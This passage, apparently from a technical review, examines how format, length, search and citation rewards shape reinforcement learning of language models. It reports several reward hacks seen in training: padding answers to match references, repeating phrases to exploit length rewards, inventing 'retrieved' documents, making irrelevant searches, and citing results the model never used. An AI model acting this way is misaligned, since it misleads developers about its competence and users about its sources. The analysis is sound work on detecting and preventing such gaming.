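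The loophole is a bigger risk on problems the model can't solve. Zhao and colleagues used standard GRPO, which magnifies small differences in format reward when every rollout is wrong. In such a group, an empty set of tags gets a higher advantage than a serious attempt with a misplaced blank line.

### Training on format alone

These systems combine a format reward with an accuracy reward, which makes it hard to tell what the format reward contributes. Two studies from 2025 isolated its effect by training models with only a format reward. Both rewarded a final answer in the expected form, not think tags, so they measure the value of readable answers more than the value of marking off the reasoning.

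In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 to any response with something inside the box for the final answer, whether or not it was right. After 300 steps of GRPO, the accuracy of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had risen by 13.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, more than the format reward did, which is a reason not to read much into any of these gains.

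Most of the improvement came from the model switching from ordinary language to code. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Yet answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. By step 150 of training on the format reward, 93% of answers contained code. The model was then getting 110 more problems right than before, and 83 of these came from problems on which it had switched to code. Its accuracy was 71.4% at step 150 but fell back to about 63% by step 300.

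Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the format reward only to responses that did not contain the word "python", and the gain disappeared. They also forced the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This alone raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, a slightly larger gain than 300 steps of training with the format reward produced.

The same instruction lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama and OLMo models also gained little from training on format, or got worse, because they had no useful habit for the reward to bring out. One OLMo model wrote code often and badly. The format reward lowered its accuracy, but the version that also barred Python raised it by 8.9 points. Xie and colleagues had tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B for *Logic-RL*, but its habit of writing code kept violating their layout rules. Penalising the code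 blocks didn't fully solve the problem, and they chose another model. On maths problems, such a penalty would have discouraged the model's most successful method.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, found larger effects and tested more kinds of model. Their format reward was 1 if the answer followed the conventions of a mathematical solution, which they checked with symbolic mathematics software, and 0 otherwise. For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast with this reward as with a reward for right answers. Those steps produced about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model barely improved after that, even when trained for 100 steps.

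The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks. The last column gives the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from rewarding right answers.

| Model | Before | Right answers rewarded | Format alone rewarded | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
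| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

The share is much lower for the Llama and Mistral models, which fits the pattern in *Spurious Rewards*. The Llama model had also received extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning, so its gain doesn't contradict the poor results that Shao and colleagues got with ordinary Llama models. DeepSeek-Math-7B started at 0.3%, which is so low for a mathematics model that it was probably giving answers the marking program couldn't read.

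Xin and colleagues also tried adding a reward for length. It rose until the response reached half the maximum length of 3,072 tokens, then fell. A response in the wrong format could not earn a total above zero. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.8, compared with 53.0 when it was rewarded for right answers. When they instead added a reward that kept rising with length to the correctness reward, responses grew so quickly that by step 54, 52.9% of them hit the limit and were cut off. Even with the better design, some responses repeated phrases, which they saw as a possible way of exploiting the length reward.

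### How much of the gain is easier marking

A benchmark score depends on whether a program can find the answer as well as on whether the answer is right, so a model that solves a problem but doesn't put its answer in the required box may get no credit. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced much of the improvement without any training.

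Figures from Xin and colleagues allow an estimate of this effect's size. On MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B formatted its answer correctly 87.3% of the time and got the right answer 61.7% of the time. Assuming the grading program never credits a badly formatted answer, 70.7% of the well-formatted answers were right. After training on format alone, 96.3% of answers were well formatted and 70.1% were right, so accuracy among well-formatted answers rose only to 72.8%. On this estimate, formatting accounts for about 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. Rewarding right answers raised the score by 12.3 points, about 5.4 of which came from formatting.

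The estimate assumes that the badly formatted answers would have been right as often as the others. If the model lost the format mainly on hard problems, formatting explains less. But there is another sign that the starting score was too low. The 61.7% comes from a test that let the model choose its words with some randomness. When the model always chose the most probable word, the same untrained model scored 50.8%. The setting changed the starting score by about 11 points, while the format-trained model scored between 70% and 73% either way. Training on format therefore appears to add about 22 points measured from the lower starting score, but only 8.4 from the higher one.

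Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. They gave the models 64 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, the untrained and format-trained models each solved 94.0% of the problems, and the model rewarded for right answers solved 94.4%. This supports their view for problems of that difficulty, although scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear. On AIME 2024, rewarding right answers raised the score from 63.3% to 73.3%, while rewarding format alone raised it to 66.7%. But that test has only 30 problems, so the gains were three problems and one problem respectively.

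Papers from 2026 have concentrated on the random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes three competing explanations for the gains and considers the question open. The gains may come from GRPO's limit on the size of updates, which can strengthen habits the model already has. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues favours this explanation. The gains may instead come from memorised problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The third possibility is that the gains reflect how strong the model already was.

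If a model has memorised answers, a format reward could raise its score just by getting it to state them in the right format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for such memory shortcuts inside the model and reported which layers were involved. But it treated any question that changed from wrong to right during training as one the model had seen before. With a format reward, this group would also include questions the model had been solving all along but answering in an unreadable form.

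Memory can't easily explain the whole effect. Xin and colleagues also tested three benchmarks that they considered free of this problem, two of them released after the Qwen model. Average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% when right answers were rewarded. Part of the gain may again come from answers being easier to mark. On AIME 2025, one of the three benchmarks, the number of problems marked correct rose from one to five out of 30.

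Shao and colleagues recommend comparing new training methods with runs that use format and random rewards, and testing them on more than one family of models. A procedure bonus that adds ten points to a Qwen model's score may have taught it a useful procedure, but the gain alone doesn't show this, because a reward for filling in the answer box added 13.8 points.

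## A bonus for searching before answering

A search brings in text from outside, whereas reasoning tags organise text the model writes itself. If the search results help the model answer correctly, the outcome reward favours searching even without a separate bonus. But the model can learn this only from rollouts in which it searches, and some models almost never do. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave a bonus for searching at the start of training and then removed it.

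### The two stages of R1-Searcher

The training questions were "multi-hop", meaning that the model must combine several facts to answer them. One example is who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. To search, the model writes a query between two markers. The training software then pauses the model, looks up the query in a copy of Wikipedia, inserts the results between two document markers and lets the model continue. A rollout can include up to eight searches.

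Stage 1 used 350 questions and this reward:

stage 1 reward = 0.5 for at least one search + 0.5 for correct format

The format is correct if the reasoning and a short answer are in their tags, the text is readable, and the model has put its queries between the markers without writing any documents itself. The model gets no reward for answering correctly.

Stage 2 used 8,148 questions. It dropped the search bonus, gave a reward for the answer and subtracted 2 for incorrect format. The answer reward was the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer:

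F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "James Madison" and the model answers "President James Madison", the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

Four possible rollouts for the Citibank question would score as follows.

| Rollout | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the founding year, then the president, and answers "James Madison" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
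| Searches for "weather" and answers "blue" | 1.0 | 0 |
| Answers "James Madison" from memory | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Searches properly and answers "James Madison", but breaks the format | 0.5 | −1.0 |

In stage 1, an irrelevant query followed by any short answer earns the full reward with less work than a proper search. The stage is too short for this to do much harm. With 16 rollouts per question and one pass through the data, stage 1 accounts for 5,600 of about 136,000 rollouts, or 4%. A short stage can be enough to teach the format because models learn a required format quickly. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the format reward levelled off long before the accuracy reward did.

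### What withdrawing the bonus leaves unenforced

In stage 2, the weather query earns nothing by itself, and a search increases the reward only if it leads to a better answer. In the earlier example, where searching lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, withdrawing the bonus makes direct answering the better policy again. As with potential-based shaping, the bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal in the end, but training may not reach that policy from where stage 1 left the model.

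The bonus still matters because it changes what the model tries. If a model searches in 1% of its rollouts, a group of 16 rollouts for one question has an 85% chance of containing no searches, and the answer reward then has no successful search to reinforce. If stage 1 raises that rate to 30%, nearly every group will include a search.

Stage 2 doesn't require the model to search, however. A correct answer from memory earns the full 1.0, even if the developer wanted one that readers could check against a source. The reward doesn't penalize useless searches either, so the model may keep making them as long as they don't reduce accuracy. It also doesn't measure whether the model used the search results, a problem that a later method, Proof-of-Use, addresses.

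A search can also come too late to correct a mistake. As a baseline, Song and colleagues trained a model to imitate 4,768 good solutions, most of which included searches. Asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, this model assumed from memory that the king was George III, searched only for the date of his death, and answered 1820. A model trained with the two-stage reward first searched for the last king, found William IV, and answered 1837. Both models made a real and relevant search, so both would have earned the same search bonus.

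### Results and the choice of answer reward

Song and colleagues tested the trained models on four sets of multi-hop questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0% on HotpotQA and 65.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two sets that also supplied its training questions. ReARTeR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, scored 50.6% and 53.4% using GPT-4o-mini as its model. The two methods were nearly equal on the sets that R1-Searcher had not trained on. Both scored 54.4% on Bamboogle, and R1-Searcher scored 31.4% to ReARTeR's 30.2% on MuSiQue. Part of R1-Searcher's lead on the first two sets may therefore come from training on similar questions.

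They also compared F1 for scoring answers in stage 2 with exact match, which requires the answer to be the same as the reference, and cover exact match, which requires only that the answer contain the reference. Both alternatives gave 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The table shows how often the trained models' answers contained the reference.

| Answer reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
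|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover exact match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

With cover exact match, the model often wrote long answers full of extraneous information. This hack is predictable, because every extra name or date is another chance to include the reference answer. F1 discourages it. If the reference answer is "James Madison", a 20-word answer that contains it earns 1 under cover exact match but only 4/22, or 0.18, under F1.

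Song and colleagues suggest that exact match did badly because it is too strict for open-ended questions. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, successfully trained search models with exact match as the only reward. Their reward gave 0 for a wrong answer instead of −1, and they used a different training algorithm.

### Invented documents

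Song and colleagues list three other problems that they saw during development, without saying how often each occurred:

- The model wrote its own "retrieved" documents without making a query.
- A Qwen base model, trained with no penalty for drifting from its starting point, sometimes produced nonsense late in training.
- The Llama model, when trained without stage 1, skipped searching entirely and answered directly.

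The invented documents are a problem because an answer reward can't distinguish them from real ones. If the model knows the answer, it can write a passage containing it, "read" the passage and answer correctly. Such passages may also improve its accuracy by helping it recall what it knows. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a training method in which a model writes both the queries and the search results. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 43.1% on six question sets without a search engine. The same model averaged 37.1% when trained with real searches by Search-R1's method, and 38.6% when trained to reason without search steps.

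Real results can still be much better. When Fan and colleagues replaced up to three of the self-written results per question with real ones, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 47.9% for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell from 43.1% to 35.5% for the Llama model. Accuracy is therefore an unreliable sign of whether the documents are real. This method invents them openly, which is harmless enough, but readers will reasonably assume that a passage labelled as a search result has a source.

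R1-Searcher treats an invented document as a format error and penalizes it by 2 points in stage 2. A penalty like this works only after the model has broken the rule and the check has caught it. Alternatively, the software can make the violation impossible by setting the probability of the marker that opens a document to zero whenever the model is writing, so that only the search system can produce it. The model then has nothing to unlearn, and the developer can keep the restriction in place after training, when there are no more penalties.

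Search-R1's software stops the model at the end of each query, runs the search and inserts the results, so every completed query gets a real reply. But the software stops the model only when it closes a query or an answer, or ends its text. As described, this doesn't prevent the model from writing its own document block before one of those points.

Both systems also use loss masking, which leaves the retrieved text out of the calculation that updates the model. Otherwise, training would treat the documents as the model's own words and make them more or less probable. In Search-R1, masking raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1%. But masking doesn't stop the model from inventing documents. If the software finds documents by their markers instead of by its own log of what it inserted, it will mask invented documents too, and the penalty then can't directly make their wording less likely.

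Even with the marker completely blocked, the model can still write "the search results show that..." in its reasoning without having searched. Software also can't block an irrelevant query, because it can block only what it can recognise while the model is writing. The software could ensure a search happens by automatically looking up every question, as standard retrieval-augmented generation does. But on multi-hop questions, the model often needs one result before it can write the next query. For example, to find who was president when Citibank was founded, it first has to find the founding year, 1812.

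### Rewarding what the search finds

Another option is to reward the results of the search. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with only an exact-match reward. In 23.4% of its rollouts, it skipped the search, repeated a query or made an invalid one. It answered correctly in 19.8% of these rollouts, compared with 52.0% of the others. Poor searching may not have caused the wrong answers, since hard questions may lead to both. Two-thirds of the rollouts that failed to find the answer had none of these faults, so a reward for avoiding them would miss most failures.

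Their method, DeSA, also has two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is 1 for an exact match. The weather query would now earn nothing unless "James Madison" happened to appear in the results.

| | Faulty searching | Reference found | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
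| DeSA after stage 1 | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after stage 2 | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

The model can also game the better reward if stage 1 runs too long. After about 50 steps, exact match fell abruptly while the share of references found kept rising. Stage 1 doesn't reward the answer, so training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to give one. When Wang and colleagues started stage 2 from later checkpoints, the model needed substantially more training to recover and training was less stable. They recommend switching just before exact match falls, which requires tracking exact match even though it isn't part of the stage 1 reward. The check for references is also rough, since a short reference such as a year or "yes" can appear in an irrelevant passage.

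*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model has gathered enough evidence to answer the question. After searching, the model copies out the relevant evidence. A second model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tries to answer using only the question and this evidence. The F1 score of its answer is the evidence reward. The total reward is the sum of this score, the F1 score of the first model's own answer, and up to 0.4 for format.

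This is stricter than looking for the reference in the text, because another model has to be able to use the evidence. But the reward doesn't depend on where the evidence came from. Although the instructions require the original wording, a model that knows the answer could earn the same reward by writing a convincing sentence from memory, which is equivalent to inventing a document. Comparing the evidence with the search log would catch this.

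The format reward in *R-Search* doesn't penalise skipping the search. A model that answers directly in the right tags gets the full 0.4, including the 0.2 meant for well-formed evidence, while one that searches but formats its evidence badly gets only 0.2. The incentive to search has to come from the other two rewards.

### Whether a search bonus is needed

Search-R1 is the main evidence that a model can learn to search without a bonus for it. It also had no format reward, and its prompt only told the model that it could search if it lacked some knowledge. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the number of searches still rose during training. The model's average accuracy reached 43.1%, compared with 27.6% for the same model trained without a search engine.

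Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) showed in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* that how often a model searches depends on how useful the search is. When they replaced the search engine with one that returned random passages, the model quickly stopped using it. With a weak keyword search engine, it gradually searched more often to compensate. Both adjustments were sensible, but a permanent search bonus would have discouraged the model from abandoning the random search engine.

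They also tested a format reward for search models. A right answer earned 1 in the correct format and 1 − λ otherwise, while a wrong answer earned λ in the correct format and 0 otherwise. They set λ to 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the size of the model. If λ were above 0.5, a well-formatted wrong answer would earn more than a badly formatted right one. Their code accepts reasoning followed directly by an answer, with no search in between, so this reward teaches the model how to search without requiring it to search.

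They conclude that the format reward consistently improves performance, but average accuracy rose in only eight of their twelve comparisons and fell in the other four. The largest gain, from 30.3% to 38.9%, was for a 3-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy fell under both training algorithms for the 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions.

They tested a retrieval reward that added 0.1 when the retrieved text contained the reference answer but the final answer was wrong, and it gave worse results. The table compares this reward with the two that gave credit for retrieval whether or not the answer was right. The *R-Search* figures are average F1 scores, and the others are average exact match. PPO is an older training algorithm that uses a critic.

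| Added reward | Model and algorithm | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference found, wrong answers only | Qwen 3B base, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| | Qwen 3B base, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| | Qwen 7B base, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| | Qwen 7B base, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Reference found, first stage only (DeSA) | Qwen 3B instruct, GRPO | 33.6 | 36.3 |
| | Qwen 7B instruct, GRPO | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Evidence step and its rewards (*R-Search*) | Qwen 3B instruct, GRPO | 49.2 | 52.4 |
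| | Qwen 7B instruct, GRPO | 57.2 | 58.6 |

Jin, Yoon and colleagues infer that the answer reward is enough to teach good searching, whereas Wang and colleagues conclude that it isn't. A difference in their rewards may explain much of the disagreement. Jin, Yoon and colleagues give a model that finds the right document an extra 0.1 only if it fails to answer correctly, which narrows the reward gap between reading the document well and reading it badly. DeSA, the method from Wang and colleagues, avoids this by giving the retrieval and answer rewards in separate stages. When Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards in a single stage with equal weight, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 35.0%, compared with 33.6% for exact match alone and 36.3% for two stages.

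The starting models also differ, and this can matter more than the retrieval reward. The 3-billion-parameter base model reached 38.9% with only answer and format rewards, more than the instruction-tuned model of the same size reached with DeSA. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain in *R-Search* came from the evidence rewards, because the comparison removed the evidence step along with them. Writing out the evidence might have helped even without a reward.

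None of these comparisons tests a plain bonus for searching. The closest evidence is that Llama skipped searching when Song and colleagues omitted stage 1, but they report no accuracy for that run and no matching run for Qwen. Fan and colleagues' results fit the idea that this Llama model needs help with searching, since it was slightly less accurate after Search-R1's training than after training without search. But the lower accuracy doesn't show that it searched too rarely, because it may have used the results poorly.

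Llama isn't the only model that seldom searches at first. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it rarely searched early in training. With PPO it slowly learned to search and averaged 34.4%, while with GRPO its training collapsed and it averaged 10.0%. An ordinary Qwen base model of the same size averaged 43.4% with PPO and 42.0% with GRPO. A short search bonus is therefore most likely to help when the starting model seldom searches. A developer can measure how often it searches with a few hundred rollouts before training.

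## Searches made but not used

A search bonus can get a model to send queries, but the model may still ignore the results. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking, which they define as a policy earning high reward through properly formatted tool calls and correct answers while its reasoning and actions don't depend on the content the tools return. They describe two symptoms in deep research agents, which answer a question through many rounds of searching, reading and reasoning. The agent settles on one tool or one fixed pattern of calls, and its reasoning and answer stay the same when the content of a search result is changed.

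### Why a decorative search costs nothing

Ma and colleagues write the usual reward for such agents as

R = λ × format reward + (1 − λ) × answer reward

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the model already knows that James Madison was president when Citibank was founded. If it searches, reads the results and answers correctly, it earns 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. If it searches for "weather", ignores the results and answers from memory, it also earns 1. The two rollouts get the same advantage in a GRPO group, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the real search.

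On a question the model can't answer from memory, a useful search earns a reward of 1, while a search whose results the model ignores earns only 0.2. The ordinary reward therefore trains the model to use search results, but only on questions where it needs them. The risk of tool-call hacking should be greatest when the model can already answer most of the training questions without searching.

Ma and colleagues blame training signals that "primarily reward the act of calling tools". This fits the first stage of R1-Searcher, which gave a reward of 0.5 for a search, better than it fits their own formula. Their format reward only checks that any tool calls are well formed, so a well-formed call whose result the model ignores neither raises nor lowers it.

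They also argue that retrieval is more exposed to this problem than code execution. When a model runs a program, the output usually goes straight into the answer, and a mistake shows up as a wrong value or an error message. A search result affects the answer only through the model's reading of it, and the model may already remember the same fact. The difference is one of degree, since a model can also run a program to confirm a result it has already worked out.

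### Reasoning that skips the results

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked whether several trained search models used the results of their searches. Among other models, they compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, one rewarded only for right answers and the other also given the format reward that Jin, Yoon and colleagues had tested. A language model judged whether the reasoning used the results. The table gives averages over seven question sets, in percent.

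| | Answer reward only | With format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning after a search uses the results | 60.8 | 36.3 |
| Final reasoning contains the answer | 80.8 | 15.0 |

With the format reward, the model often read the results, wrote only that it still needed to find something out, and searched again. It tended to repeat this until it reached the search limit and had to answer. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the difference in behavior.

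However, these scores measure what the model writes, and a model can use a fact from its search results without first writing it down, as this one probably did. The same base model had averaged only 27.6% without a search engine, so the search results must have contributed to many of the answers. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) describes an equally ambiguous case. An agent called ReSearch retrieved conclusive evidence about who won the first Celebrity Big Brother, wrote that it still had to find the winner, and later gave the right name, Jack Dee. It may have remembered the name or read it in the search results. Distinguishing the two requires testing whether the answer depends on the search results, and Ma and colleagues built such a test into their reward.

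### How Proof-of-Use checks each step

Proof-of-Use first fine-tunes the model on solutions written by GPT-5 in the required layout. Ma and colleagues kept only solutions that had three to ten steps and passed the layout checks. The reinforcement learning then relies on a fixed procedure for every step.

The agent can search the web, open a web page, or query a local document collection or a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts about people, places and things. All four tools return results in the same form, each with an identifier assigned by the software, so the model can cite any result by its identifier.

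After each tool call, the model must begin its reasoning by stating whether the results were helpful, yes or no. It must also list the identifiers of the results it found helpful, or leave the list empty if the answer is no.

The citation reward is +1 for a step in which the tags are well formed, the verdict matches the list, and every cited identifier exists in the results. Otherwise it is −1. The software averages this reward over the steps, and a model that answers without calling a tool gets 0. The check catches invented sources because the software keeps a record of the results it returned. It doesn't test whether the verdict is correct, so a model that outputs yes and cites the first result every time gets the full +1.

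The evidence-sensitive reward is meant to catch that. Let q be the probability the model gives to the verdict "yes". The software changes a search result, computes the new probability q′, and pays

evidence-sensitive reward = s × (q′ − q)

If the model's output was yes, the software replaces the text of the cited results with passages on an unrelated topic, and s is −1, so the model earns reward when its confidence falls. If the output was no, the software replaces a randomly chosen result with a passage that another language model wrote to look relevant, and s is +1, so the model earns reward when its confidence rises.

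Suppose the model finds a page saying that Citibank was founded in 1812 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The software swaps the page for one about gardening, and the probability falls to 0.2. The reward is −1 × (0.2 − 0.9) = 0.7. A model that says yes to everything might go from 0.95 to 0.93, for a reward of only 0.02. If the model had given "yes" a probability of 0.1, planting a plausible passage might raise it to 0.6, for a reward of 0.5. The test takes little compute because the software recomputes the verdict without generating a new rollout. In the main experiments, it tests one step per rollout, chosen at random from those with valid citations.

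The answer-support reward comes from a language model that rates, from 0 to 1, how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. It is 0 if the model used no tool or had no valid citation step. A separate correctness reward compares the answer with the reference. The answer reward mixes the two:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

Here c is a running average of the model's correctness, τ (tau) is a threshold, and κ (kappa) sets how sharply the weight α changes around that threshold. With κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, values chosen here for illustration, α is 0.88 when the model is right 30% of the time and 0.12 when it is right 70% of the time. The model therefore earns most of this reward for supported answers early in training and for correct answers later.

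A format gate gives a reward of −1 to any rollout with malformed basic tags. Every other rollout gets the average of the citation, evidence-sensitive and answer rewards.

### What the combined reward pays for

The table gives this formula's results for five rollouts late in training, with α at 0.12. Here the evidence-sensitive reward counts as zero when there is no search.

| Rollout | Citation | Evidence-sensitive | Answer | Total |
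|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, verdict responds to the evidence | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Right answer from memory, says yes to everything, cites a result that agrees | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wrong answer taken from a misleading page, verdict responds to the evidence | 1 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Wrong answer that the cited result doesn't support, says yes to everything | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.34 |
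| Right answer without searching | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

The ordinary reward would have scored the first two rollouts equally, while Proof-of-Use separates them by 0.23. But it also gives the right answer without a search the lowest score of the five, below a wrong answer with a useless citation. The citation and evidence-sensitive rewards are added whether or not the answer is right, and they do not shrink during training. A developer who wants every answer to have a source may accept that, but the reward still strongly encourages searching, even on questions where searching lowers accuracy.

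The bigger weakness is that the evidence-sensitive reward scores the verdict and not the answer. A model could learn to recognise whether a passage is on topic, give accurate verdicts, and still answer from memory. It would receive the same 0.90 as a model that used the evidence. Another problem is that the planted passages need only look relevant and may be false. Rewarding the model for becoming more confident in them may teach it to call convincing fabrications helpful.

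### Results against ordinary rewards

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and tested it on seven question sets totaling 3,197 questions. They mainly compared it with DeepResearcher+, an existing research agent they retrained with the same tools and ordinary format and answer rewards. The judge score is a language model's assessment of whether the answer is right.

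| Question set | DeepResearcher+ judge | Proof-of-Use judge | DeepResearcher+ F1 | Proof-of-Use F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67.4 | 78.0 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 | 51.1 | 55.7 |

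Proof-of-Use is ahead everywhere, by an average of 7.2 points on the judge score and 4.6 points on F1. The F1 gap may be more reliable, because Proof-of-Use was also trained with a language model's judgement of correctness as a reward, and a model can learn to write answers that such judges score highly. On F1, at least one of the other methods in the comparison beat it on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle.

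The comparison also leaves the cause of the gain unclear. Proof-of-Use started from a model fine-tuned on GPT-5's solutions. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, since the model scored only 45.5 on HotpotQA without reinforcement learning. But Ma and colleagues do not report training the fine-tuned model with ordinary rewards, which would show how much the new rewards added.

They did vary the rewards within their method. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score, which suggests the evidence-sensitive reward helps. Removing the answer-support reward made training very unstable, and it frequently collapsed in the later stages. Replacing the adaptive mix with a fixed average slowed early learning and lowered the final score.

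Zhou and colleagues found that the opposite order worked better in their method, VERITAS. They rewarded only correct answers for the first pass through the data, then gradually added a small reward for reasoning that used the search results. Exact match averaged 44.7%, and the reasoning used the results 69.7% of the time. When they applied the second reward from the start, exact match was 43.3% and the reasoning used the results 76.6% of the time. They call this reward hacking because the model's faithfulness score rose while its accuracy fell. That seems too strong for a loss of 1.4 points, particularly as 43.3% is no worse than the 43.1% that Search-R1 reached without a faithfulness reward.

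Ma and colleagues also tested their model on two sets of biomedical questions with a search tool that was new to it, then added an irrelevant tool as a distraction.

| | BioASQ | PQArefEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher+ | 37.1 | 42.4 |
| DeepResearcher | 38.9 | 42.1 |
| DeepResearcher, with irrelevant tool | 31.8 | 37.6 |
| Proof-of-Use | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| Proof-of-Use, with irrelevant tool | 43.9 | 48.3 |

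The irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's scores by 7.1 and 4.5 points, but Proof-of-Use's by only 1.7 and 0.4. This may be the most useful practical result in the paper, because real systems often give a model tools that don't suit the question. The smaller drop is plausibly due to Proof-of-Use's training, which teaches the model to judge whether each result was helpful and to try another tool if it wasn't.

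### Whether the baseline was hacking

Ma and colleagues' evidence of tool-call hacking relies heavily on how evenly an agent uses its tools. They measure this with an entropy score that is 1 when the agent uses all tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. DeepResearcher's score fell during training. DeepResearcher+ ended up making 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens a page.

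This is poor tool use, and it may explain why adding tools lowered DeepResearcher's judge score on five of the seven question sets. But it isn't evidence that the agent ignored what it found. Search-R1 has only one tool, so it would always score 0, yet searching raised its accuracy a lot. An agent that rotated through all its tools and read nothing could score 1. It can also be sensible to drop a tool whose results don't help.

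In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the results of a call with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next check. The Proof-of-Use model wrote that the result was unhelpful and that it would try another tool. DeepResearcher's response fits the definition of tool-call hacking, and Ma and colleagues say they saw this behaviour consistently. However, they show only one step and give no rate. They also don't report how often the final answer stayed the same after such a change, which would show how common tool-call hacking is.

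Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured something close to that figure in models that had not been trained as search agents. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages it had been given, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it was relying on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it was answering from memory. Most claims followed the passages. Memory accounted for 1.2% of the testable claims in the smallest Qwen model, 8.2% in the 7-billion-parameter one and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

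The rate also depended on how implausible the false date was. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Ignoring a passage that is wrong by a century is good judgement. In about a quarter of its answers, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false value from the passage, stated the true one and objected to the source. This is arguably the best response, but a reward for changing the answer whenever the evidence changes would discourage it.

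### Citations that agree with the answer

In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A citation therefore does little to distinguish the two. They also used a standard program to check whether the cited passage supported the claim, and it separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance.

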